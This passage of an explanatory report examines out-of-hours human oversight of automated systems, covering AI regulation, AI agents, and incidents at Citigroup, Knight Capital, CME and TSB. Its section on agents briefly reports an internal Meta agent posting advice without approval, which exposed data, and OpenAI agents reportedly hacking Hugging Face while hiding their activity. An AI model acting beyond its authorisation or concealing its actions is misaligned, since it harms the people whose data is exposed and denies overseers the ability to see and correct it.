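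In both cases the staff stopped the pumps but restarted them without finding out what was wrong. Limiting how long the pumps can run on each attempt doesn't limit the total time they run, so the rule for restarting matters as much as the rule for stopping. The restarting rule is harder to follow at night, when somebody has to look for oil in the dark.

A time limit that starts with an alarm also doesn't help if no alarm is raised. In November 2023 an underwater pipeline off Louisiana began leaking at about 19:00 and released 1.1 million gallons of oil. NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release* found that the control system had data indicating a leak for more than 11 hours but did not alert the operator. S&P Global reports that the regulator later proposed its largest ever pipeline safety penalty.

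R157 is more robust than these written procedures because the car enforces the limit. A driver who ignores the request can't keep the car going by deciding the warning is probably false. A pipeline company could have software stop the pumps after ten minutes without an explanation, and lock them until someone outside the control room has checked the line.

False alarms are the usual objection to an automatic stop, and they may keep interrupting the flow of oil on some pipelines, but in the year before the rupture, Enbridge's control room attributed only three leak alarms on this one to column separation. Even if all three had led to an unnecessary shutdown, the cost would have been tiny compared with $767 million. A stronger objection is that shutting down a pipeline changes the pressure inside it, so an automatic stop would need careful design. The pipe at Marshall was badly cracked and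 burst at a normal operating pressure, but less than a minute earlier the operator had raised the pressure at a valve as part of the shutdown.

It would also need a trigger that works during a restart, when the leak software was least reliable. The simplest is probably the amount of missing oil. Before restarting, staff could enter how much oil they expect to need to refill the pipe, and the software would stop the pumps once the shortfall at the other end exceeded that amount by a set margin. An operator who believed the cause was column separation then couldn't keep pumping for an hour to test the theory.

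## What do AI laws and guidance say about out-of-hours oversight?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have human overseers who can stop them, but it doesn't specify how quickly an overseer must respond. Neither does guidance on AI agents from Singapore, a US financial regulator and Microsoft. The nearest thing to a deadline is in data protection law, which normally gives an organisation a month to deal with a request for human intervention.

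The EU AI Act's oversight duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Organisations already have to help staff who operate AI, including those on night shifts, to understand it.

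The Act's list of standalone high-risk uses includes sorting job applications and assessing whether people are creditworthy, so it would cover a bank's loan software. The list makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the software that held the €40,000 transfer would probably fall outside these duties.

### Who must be able to intervene?

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, sets out the provider's duties. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override its decisions, and stop it in a safe state with a button or something similar. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

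The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers who have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". For a manager on call at 03:00, that would reasonably mean knowing how the system tends to fail, being able to log in from home, and being allowed to switch the system off without first contacting a director.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, as the Act defines it, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This rule has the same weakness as the US rule on closing pipeline valves, because the duty to act starts only when somebody recognises the problem. If nobody monitors the system over a weekend, the deployer may have no reason to suspend it until Monday.

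Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law. They still have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. An organisation would need about seven people to keep two reviewers on duty outside office hours, and without that cover a match at 02:00 would have to wait until morning.

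### Must somebody be available whenever the system runs?

The best argument that the EU AI Act requires out-of-hours oversight is the wording of Article 14, which says people must be able to oversee systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". That includes 03:00 if a system rejects loan applications then. Overseers must also be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and a stop button is useless if everyone who can press it is asleep and unreachable.

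There are several arguments against this reading. Article 14 is mainly about design, so a provider can comply by building a system that people could oversee, even if nobody does so on a given night. Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 26 lets deployers decide how to organise their staff to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

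The Act also sets specific numbers for some requirements. It requires two people to confirm a biometric match, at least six months of logs, and an application within 48 hours for permission to use certain biometric searches in a criminal investigation. The EU's trading rules require firms to keep their monitoring staff contactable "at all times". The AI Act's drafters could have used the same words to require overseers to be on duty around the clock, but they did not.

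The second reading is stronger, but it still requires a deployer to plan for out-of-hours risks. If oversight has to be proportionate to risk, the amount of cover should depend on how much harm the system can do before a person returns. Loan software could run overnight and hold its refusals until someone has checked a sample at 09:00. AI that protects the electricity supply might cause a blackout within minutes, so it needs a person on duty or an automatic way to reach a safe state.

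The provider's instructions may determine how much out-of-hours oversight a particular system needs. Deployers have to follow these instructions, so if constant monitoring is required, they have to have staff on duty overnight or switch the system off. A provider that sells to small firms has a commercial reason to require less monitoring. Buyers should check the instructions on unattended use before they sign a contract.

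Regulators will also have to decide how to test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers checklists with items such as whether overseers have had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are simple, but they may not achieve the Act's aim of reducing risk, and there is no limit to how detailed they could become. A company could meet both of those requirements even when its only trained overseer was on a flight and could not be reached. It would be more useful to telephone the overseer at 03:00 on a Sunday and time how long it takes to stop the system.

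### How long can a request for human intervention take?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When an organisation relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

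Under Article 12 of the same law, the organisation must tell the person what it has done about the request without undue delay, and within a month at the latest. It can take two more months if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary. Someone whose loan application is rejected at 02:00 on Sunday 6 December 2026 and who objects immediately might therefore wait until early January for an answer, or until early March if the organisation takes the extra time.

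The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows automated decisions in more situations but keeps the right to human intervention. It doesn't set a special deadline for urgent cases. It treats a decision as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, so an analyst who is woken overnight and approves a decision without reviewing it may not count as meaningful involvement.

These rights let people challenge a decision after it is made. Waiting a month may be acceptable for a loan decision, but it is far too long for someone whose account is blocked on a Friday night with rent due on Saturday. The UK's next-business-day limit for explaining a delayed payment is more useful here, though the explanation could still come after the rent is due.

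### Overseers without authority or means

An overseer on the rota may not be able to overrule the software. The EDPS's September 2025 paper on human oversight also describes several mistaken assumptions that are especially risky at night.

An automated system won't necessarily hand over cases it can't handle. It can detect that it is very uncertain and still carry on, unless its designers have given it an explicit way to escalate. During the day, a colleague might notice an odd result anyway, but at night the software's own alert may be the only warning.

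Another is that overseers have the authority and the means to override. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used software to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to overrule it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

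Targets can have the same effect as a ban. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid, and sent them debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because managers wanted a high volume. A night analyst whose bonus depends on clearing the queue by 06:00 has a similar incentive to skip proper reviews.

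The EDPS also cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. If people put their employer first even in an experiment, an on-call analyst may be reluctant to stop a profitable system at 03:00 without a manager's support.

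Most of the paper's examples are well-known failures, so they are better evidence of how oversight breaks down than of how often it does, and they aren't specifically about nights. An organisation could check its own night-time oversight by comparing override rates between shifts. If day staff overrule 4% of the software's decisions and night staff overrule 0.5% of similar ones, the night staff may lack the time, information or authority to disagree.

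### Tasks that outlast the working day

AI agents make out-of-hours oversight harder because they can work on a single task for hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR put this figure at up to 27 hours for publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks mostly involve software.

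That is more than three eight-hour days of human work. An agent may work faster than a person, and if it starts at 17:00, it could do most of the task while the office is empty. The reviewer who arrives at 09:00 then has to check work that would take a person several days, and the agent fails about half the time on tasks this long. METR found that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will pass a 40-hour working week in late January 2027.

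An agent that needs human approval can also lose a lot of time. Suppose it starts on Friday afternoon and needs approval for a payment at 20:00. If nobody is on call, it waits 61 hours, until 09:00 on Monday. Before people go home, the agent could list the approvals it is likely to need, although it will miss some.

### When should an agent ask first?

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, is the most detailed of the three sets of guidance. It recommends human approval before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as making payments or permanently deleting files. It also recommends requiring approval for unusual behaviour, and users can add their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases.

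If supervisors are unreachable, the framework suggests denying the action by default. This is sensible for a payment, but it could do harm if the agent keeps something running. Stability Solutions, a company in the framework's case studies, has 26 agents working around the clock on jobs that include monitoring and fixing network problems. If such an agent needed permission to restart a failed server at 03:00 and nobody answered, the refusal would prolong the outage. Choosing a default for each type of action, as a bank does for different payments, would be better.

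In another case study, moving the approval to office hours avoids the problem. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director signs an authorisation specifying which employee records the agent can use and the maximum total payout. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The agent could then run at midnight without further approval, though an error within the limits would still go through.

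Approvals can also last longer than the person who gave them expects. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. An engineer who approves a command on Tuesday afternoon may therefore be approving it for Saturday night. CodeBuddy reduces the risk by asking again if a command looks suspicious, even if the engineer has approved similar ones.

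FINRA's December 2025 report is much less specific. It warns that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that their long chains of reasoning can be hard to audit. It suggests that brokers consider where to involve a person, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. A later FINRA post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, adds that agents lack tacit knowledge and may be less transparent and predictable than normal supervision is designed for. FINRA's existing supervision rules still apply, so a broker remains responsible for a bad trade an agent makes at night.

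Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is about how the AI itself should behave. Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'* reports that the company's models must stop when a person tells them to, stay within the scope people have authorised, and fail a task if the only way to finish it is to break the rules. Microsoft planned to collect public feedback on the draft for six weeks before using it to train its models.

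The rule about failing a task would be the most useful one at night because it works without anyone watching, while the rule about obeying a stop command matters only if someone is awake to give one. Under the first rule, an agent that reaches the limit of its authority at 02:00 should stop and leave the task unfinished.

### Monitoring and stopping a running agent

| | Monitoring | Stopping | Response time for people |
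|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Automatic alerts, with human review in proportion to the risk | Pause on high-priority alerts; shut down in a catastrophe | None |
| FINRA | Consider how to track actions and decisions | Consider controls that restrict the agent | None |
| Microsoft's draft | The AI must communicate in ways people can understand | The AI must never resist shutdown | None |

IMDA's approach to alerts suits a night rota. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, which could be the next morning. After a high-priority alert, the agent may have to pause until a person has assessed the problem. A slow response then delays the agent's work but doesn't let the damage grow, provided that pausing is safe.

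IMDA wants organisations to measure how long people take to review an agent's actions because it is worried about reviews that are too short. A reviewer who approves a complicated plan in three seconds has probably not read it. A night team should separately measure the wait before somebody opens a request, which should be short, and the time spent reading it, which shouldn't be too short. An average of the combined time could hide both problems, because a request that waits 30 minutes and gets a three-second glance would look almost the same as one that somebody opens after ten minutes and studies for 20.

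Monitoring is also harder if agents hide what they do. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and at times tried to hide their activity. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the incident a warning shot. IMDA recommends keeping logs that nobody can delete, which would at least let staff on the morning shift find out what happened overnight.

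### How often do people step in?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work in response to a message. But experienced users let it work without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

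Experienced users seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent, which works only while they are watching. If they leave it running overnight with the same settings, it keeps its automatic approvals, but nobody is there to interrupt it or to answer its questions, which become the main safeguard. These figures are from early 2026 and cover one coding product, so they may not apply to newer models or to agents that make payments.

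The Verge reported in March 2026 that wrong advice from an internal AI agent at Meta had led to staff having unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. An engineer had asked the agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on a company forum without the engineer's approval. An employee then followed the advice. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and fixed the problem.

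The two hours include both noticing and correcting the mistake. The engineer never had a chance to approve the post, so a faster reviewer wouldn't have helped. A technical block on posting without permission probably would have, and IMDA recommends such controls over written instructions for higher-risk actions. Without one, the length of the exposure depends on how soon someone notices. If the same mistake had happened as the office closed on a Friday, the data could have stayed exposed all weekend.

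## What went wrong at Citigroup and Knight Capital?

At Citigroup's London trading arm in 2022, two monitoring teams missed a huge mistaken order, although their software had raised alerts within seconds. At the US broker Knight Capital in 2012, senior staff saw strange trades as soon as the market opened but took 45 minutes to stop them. In both cases, a hard block would have helped far more than a faster human response.

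### How $58 million became $444 billion

Monday 2 May 2022 was a public holiday in the UK, but exchanges in much of Europe were open. A client asked Citigroup to sell futures on a worldwide share index, and a trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk.

The order form had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created 349 orders to sell shares worth $444 billion in total. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority both investigated what happened next.

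| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors in-house trades is on leave, so another desk takes over |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the order |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, and the trader overrides all the soft blocks |
| 08:56:40 | An algorithm starts selling |
| 08:56:46 | The monitoring screen now shows 284 alerts about oversized orders |
| By 09:02 | An index of European shares has fallen just over 4% |
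| 09:07 | The trader notices that something is wrong |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the orders |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk |
| About 13:30 | The second team follows up, having had no reply |

The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 minutes and 50 seconds, an average of about $100 million a minute. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader checked the order before sending it. The field they looked at normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

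The pop-up showed only 18 of its 711 lines at once, and the trader could override the soft blocks without scrolling through the rest. A line near the bottom concerned the order's total value, but because of the missing price it showed only that the total could not be found. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that correctly gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended.

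Citigroup had, in effect, trained its traders to close that pop-up. In November 2020, another order on the same desk went wrong after a trader closed a warning about price limits. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data.

### Which automatic controls worked?

Most of the $444 billion never reached the market. The Financial Conduct Authority traced the orders through Citigroup's systems:

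| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them before they reached the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing stopped them until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls therefore stopped 307 of the 349 orders, about 94% by value, before anyone noticed the mistake. But the suspensions came late, and by 09:10:30 the algorithm had sold some shares from all but one of the 284 orders it received.

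The algorithm also limited the damage by splitting each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, so the full amount never reached the market. If the trader hadn't noticed, the algorithm would have continued working through the remaining $24.6 billion of orders that afternoon, though falling prices might have suspended some of them.

Several controls were missing or too weak:

- **A limit on the whole basket.** Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of such orders since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The London firm had only a soft block, at $100 million.
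- **A limit relative to normal trading.** Citigroup blocked any order for more than 95% of a share's average daily volume if it went straight to an exchange, but not if it went through the algorithm.
- **A lower limit on each order.** The hard block was $2 billion per share, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million.
- **A tighter price check.** The trading system suspended an order if the share's price moved by 15%. Staff had raised this from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. It suspended only eight of the orders.

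Either of the first two would have stopped every order in the basket. Citigroup added both within 11 days, which suggests that the technical work wasn't the obstacle.

The new limits still leave room for large mistakes. A $3 billion basket would be about 50 times what this trader intended, but it would fall below the $4 billion limit. Spread over 349 stocks, it would average less than $9 million per order, also below the $250 million limit. To catch an error of that size, Citigroup might still depend on a trader reading a warning or monitoring staff noticing an alert.

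### Why two monitoring teams missed it

The covering desk normally handled orders from outside clients rather than suspended orders from Citigroup's own traders, although there was a general understanding that it would take over when the usual desk was empty. The usual desk was understaffed, with one post vacant for a year despite efforts to fill it.

When share prices fell, the covering desk phoned other trading desks, searched the newswires for a cause and answered clients who were also asking why. Meanwhile, its own monitoring screen listed 284 alerts, and the system allowed it to see that they all came from one desk and one trader. The desk learned that Citigroup was involved only when a senior manager told it, after the trader had cancelled.

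Part of the problem was that the faulty order caused both the alerts and the distraction from them. A team with just enough people for a quiet holiday morning will be busiest with other work when it most needs to check the alerts. A manager arranging cover could assign one person to watch the screen and not take calls.

The second team's software collected alerts from several trading systems and filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts that morning. Filtering is a normal remedy for too many alerts, but here it hid the best clue that something unusual was happening, which was the number of alerts. A single line with the number of hidden alerts would have preserved that clue and kept the screen short.

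The team then emailed the desk, which was too busy to read the message, and waited four hours before trying again. The delay made no difference because the trader had already cancelled 20 minutes before the email. It could have mattered a great deal if the trader had not checked the risk system.

The trader noticed the problem partly by luck, after opening the risk system at 09:07 to see whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. They expected a positive position of about $1.1 billion and found a negative one of $800 million, growing quickly. They needed several attempts and another three and a half minutes to cancel the order. At its average rate, the algorithm would have sold about $350 million of shares in that time.

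### Earlier warnings at Citigroup

The Prudential Regulation Authority describes earlier incidents with some of the same weaknesses. In May 2018 an exchange rejected a large buy order and the matching sell order. The desk that provided cover in 2022 noticed one rejection but found the other only after the closing auction, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The monitoring system had listed alerts in sequence rather than by size or urgency.

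In May 2021 Citigroup's software sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same share. The exchange discovered this at 14:27. Citigroup's support team got approval from the trading desk and cancelled the original order by 14:45, after the software had generated more than a million orders. The firm's monitors had not noticed the problem because a change in January had accidentally switched off the control that would have alerted them.

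This second incident happened on an ordinary working afternoon, so the holiday doesn't explain all of Citigroup's trouble. The software never raised an alert, so more staff wouldn't have seen one. A firm can catch this kind of fault by sending a test order that should trigger an alert and checking that the alert appears, ideally on the screen the covering team uses.

Citigroup's internal auditors had also reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's controls, though it acknowledged that Citigroup had fixed a large majority of the problems its own reviews had found.

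The Financial Conduct Authority fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million for breaching their rules on care, risk management and trading controls. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling. They total £61.6 million, more than Citigroup lost on the trade.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The failure began several days before anyone lost money, according to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

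On Friday 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so any order with that setting would activate the old code if it went to the missed server.

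Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the part of the program that kept count and didn't retest the rest. As a result, the old code could keep sending orders indefinitely.

At about 08:01 on Wednesday 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff emails that contained the error "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 before the market opened at 09:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

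This was the easiest chance to prevent the loss. The faulty server hadn't yet sent the orders that caused it, so even a slow response would have been enough. An on-call engineer could have taken five minutes to answer and half an hour to become fully alert, and still had almost an hour to work out why a program that Knight had retired nine years earlier was producing errors.

But the wording of the emails wouldn't have meant much to someone who had joined since 2003. A useful alert would have identified the server that differed from the other seven and included an instruction to keep it disconnected until someone had checked it. The SEC considered that Knight could have prevented the incident by including these messages in its normal monitoring, or with a simple second check of the installation.

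### Forty-five minutes without a plan

When the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades in the shares of 154 companies, or nearly 1,500 a second.

Senior staff immediately saw large positions building up in an account that temporarily held trades Knight's systems couldn't match to customers' orders. But several systems fed into this account, so staff couldn't quickly tell which one was at fault. Their monitoring tool displayed the positions without the limits that applied to them, and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also raised no alerts, so staff had to spot breaches themselves.

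Knight relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first step, but here it made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Knight did not use the 97 emails, which named the faulty program, to diagnose the fault.

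Knight had no written procedures for an incident like this. The SEC believed the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without it, an engineer had to weigh the certain harm of stopping customers' orders against a loss that nobody had measured yet. Understandably, they tried to repair the system first, but Knight lost about $10 million a minute while they tried.

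A simple rule would have been enough, such as disconnecting the order system whenever unexplained positions exceed a set amount and finding the cause afterwards. The rule matters even more at night, when fewer people are around to share the blame for stopping a system that was working.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and was short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, and the following year it merged with another trading firm, GETCO. Knight settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the findings on its controls, and agreed to have an independent consultant review its software development, trading limits and response to incidents.

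Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. One desk started Monday's trading still using test data from a weekend rehearsal of the firm's disaster recovery plan, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check to its recovery procedure, but the SEC criticised it for fixing only that exact problem and not asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

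### What could faster people have prevented?

The two firms needed different improvements to their human response.

| | Citigroup | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 284 alerts in six seconds, on a screen that a busy desk was covering | 97 emails in 89 minutes, which staff generally didn't read |
| Cover | A team that normally did different work | Senior staff were watching when trading began |
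| Authority to stop | The trader could cancel the orders | Staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect |
| Automatic limit elsewhere in the firm | The New York desk had a hard block on total value | One trading group had automatic shutdowns for some strategies |
| Time from first faulty trade to stop | 13 minutes 50 seconds | About 45 minutes |
| Average loss per minute | $3.5 million | $10 million |

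If someone on Citigroup's covering desk had read the alerts and phoned the trader within two minutes, and the trader had then taken the same three and a half minutes to find the error and cancel, the algorithm would have stopped at about 09:02. At its average rate, it would have sold $570 million of shares, 60% less than it did. But European share prices had already fallen by then, so even a good response would have come too late for other investors.

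If Knight had stopped its orders as quickly, it would have lost about $57 million, assuming losses built up at the average rate. The actual saving might have been larger, because staff made the worst mistake, removing the good software, only after they had started trying to fix the problem.

A hard block would have done much better. Citigroup's New York limit would have cancelled the whole basket before any shares were sold. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. Those positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have worked within about a second, faster than anyone watching the screen could have acted. At Knight's overall rate of loss, a $2 million position would have cost around $140,000. Even if orders already on their way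 to the market had made that loss ten times larger, it would have been less than 1% of what Knight actually lost.

Citigroup's soft block on total value couldn't display a total because it lacked a price. A hard block that relied on the same data might also have let the order through. To prevent that, it would have to refuse any order whose value it couldn't calculate, which would stop some legitimate trades when the price feed fails.

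A limit on completed trades would also not be enough by itself. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders still waiting in the market. A system that sends thousands of orders before the first trades are reported can go well past such a limit before anything stops it.

### CME's decision not to switch

CME Group runs some of the world's largest futures markets from a data centre near Chicago. When its markets stopped completely over Thanksgiving in November 2025, the company faced a harder decision about whether to wait for a repair or move to a backup site.

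| Chicago time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 26 November | Workers at the data centre prepare its cooling towers for cold weather |
| Thursday 04:19 | The data centre's owner, CyrusOne, first tells clients about emerging problems |
| Thursday 20:41 | CME tells customers that its markets have halted |
| Friday 07:30 | Futures and options trading resumes |

*CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (Energy Connects, 2025) reports that staff and contractors hadn't followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze, which overloaded the cooling system. CME added that the first repair attempts had made things worse, much as they did at Knight. The building was about 20 years old and, according to Carrier Management (2025), lacked automatic controls that could have corrected the workers' mistake.

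CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to use it. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that the information CME had at the time pointed to a short outage. Moving to the backup site was also complicated and would have interrupted trading. If the repair had taken half an hour, waiting would have been the right choice.

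The outage lasted almost 11 hours, and CME kept telling customers that it expected a solution soon. Trading halted on a holiday evening in Chicago, which was late morning in Tokyo, and stayed halted through the London morning. Data centres commonly aim for 99.999% availability, which allows just over five minutes of downtime a year, so this outage was longer than the total downtime allowed over a century.

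A decision to wait needs a deadline, because an estimate that was reasonable at 20:41 may not be reasonable at midnight. One simple rule is to wait for as long as the switch would take, then switch if the fault still isn't fixed. If moving to New York took four hours, CME would have started at 00:41 and reopened at 04:41, nearly three hours earlier than it did. Under this rule, the markets never stay closed more than twice as long as they would if the managers had known from the start how long the repair would take.

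The rule is based only on time, but switching has other drawbacks. Customers must reconnect, and staff may make new mistakes while following a plan they rarely use. Knight's experience with its recovery test illustrates this risk. Managers might therefore reasonably wait somewhat longer than they would under the rule, provided they decide in advance how long to wait and authorize someone on duty to act when the time runs out.

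CME could also have used the day better. Bloomberg Law's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened (1)* (2025) gives the time of CyrusOne's first notice, which was more than 16 hours before the halt. It isn't clear who at CME read it on the holiday, or how serious it sounded. A warning about cooling would have justified calling in the people who run the backup site, so that any switch would take less time, though it wouldn't have justified closing the markets at 04:19.

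CyrusOne has since added backup cooling, put more engineers on site in cold weather and changed its procedures. CME had further major outages in January and February 2026, according to WatersTechnology's *CME’s Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026). CME Group (2026) reports that a new disaster recovery site in Dallas has been open for testing since June, as part of its move to Google's cloud service. Regular tests there, including some at night, would let managers measure how long it takes to switch sites instead of guessing.

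## By what standard is out-of-hours oversight judged after an incident?

US regulators ask whether a trading firm's controls were "reasonably designed". EU and UK rules require a firm's monitoring staff to respond to problems "in a timely manner". UK regulators can also fine a senior manager who didn't take "reasonable steps" to make the firm follow the rules.

| Test | Who has to meet it | What an investigator examines |
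|---|---|---|
| "Reasonably designed" | US brokers with access to the market | The firm's controls before the incident |
| "In a timely manner" | EU and UK firms that trade by algorithm | What the monitoring staff did during it |
| "Reasonable steps" | Senior managers at UK banks and similar firms | What one person did to make the firm comply |

Suppose a night monitor has a working alarm and clear instructions but ignores an alert for 40 minutes. The response wasn't timely, but the controls may still have been reasonably designed, and a manager who had recently tested them probably took reasonable steps. If the manager had instead never arranged night cover, the design and the manager's conduct would both be hard to defend, even though no night worker did anything wrong.

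### How the SEC judged Knight's controls

Knight Capital's runaway orders led to the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, according to law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight paid $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost on the trades.

Most of the SEC's criticisms concerned controls that were missing before the market opened. For example, Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, such a check would have found the fault almost at once.

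The SEC also treated the lack of guidance for staff in a serious incident as a breach. A firm's plan for the human response is therefore part of its design, and good software isn't enough if staff have to act on what it detects.

Knight's chief executive also had to certify every year that the firm's controls met the rule, but certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, which the SEC considered inadequate. Similarly, an on-call rota shows that a firm has a process without showing that anyone will answer the phone.

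### What counts as timely?

The UK version of *Real-time monitoring* doesn't define a timely response in minutes. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) still fined Citigroup, relying mainly on broader duties such as conducting business with due skill, care and diligence.

One of the PRA's criticisms was that the second monitoring team waited four hours to follow up its email. The wait did no harm because the trader had already cancelled the order, but the PRA still considered it a sign of serious failings in the firm's monitoring. This is reasonable, because the team would presumably have waited just as long if the order had still been running.

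The PRA also required an independent review. The reviewer found that Citigroup had involved senior trading and risk staff promptly once it knew about the error. A firm can therefore respond well to a problem it has recognised and still have recognised it too late.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

Carlos Abarca was the chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many then couldn't use their accounts. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve fully. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Abarca £81,620.

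The case shows what "reasonable steps" means in practice, although it was about outsourcing, not night cover. SABIS, an IT company in the same group as TSB, built and ran the platform with the help of its own suppliers. Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS.

| Date in April 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | SABIS writes that it expects to be ready, with some tests still to finish |
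| 10 | The last of four important suppliers confirms that it is ready |
| 17 | SABIS finishes the remaining tests, and Abarca tells the board that its confirmation is reliable |
| 18 | TSB decides to go ahead |
| 20–22 | The move takes place |

The PRA found that the confirmations were partly statements of good intentions or expectations, and that all but one listed unfinished work. Abarca didn't ask for an updated letter before the decision, and the board's papers didn't include the original. He also didn't check whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it.

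According to the PRA, Abarca should have:

- obtained enough evidence that SABIS and its suppliers had finished their preparations
- made sure TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services it had launched earlier
- considered what those problems implied for the services still to come.

The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct was outside the "range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. This standard allows managers to make different choices, including some that turn out badly. The PRA didn't find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless, and he had been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017.

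The PRA started with 15% of his relevant annual income of £777,357, or £116,600, then took off 30% because he settled. It made no further reduction for his cooperation or clean record. TSB paid the PRA £18.9 million.

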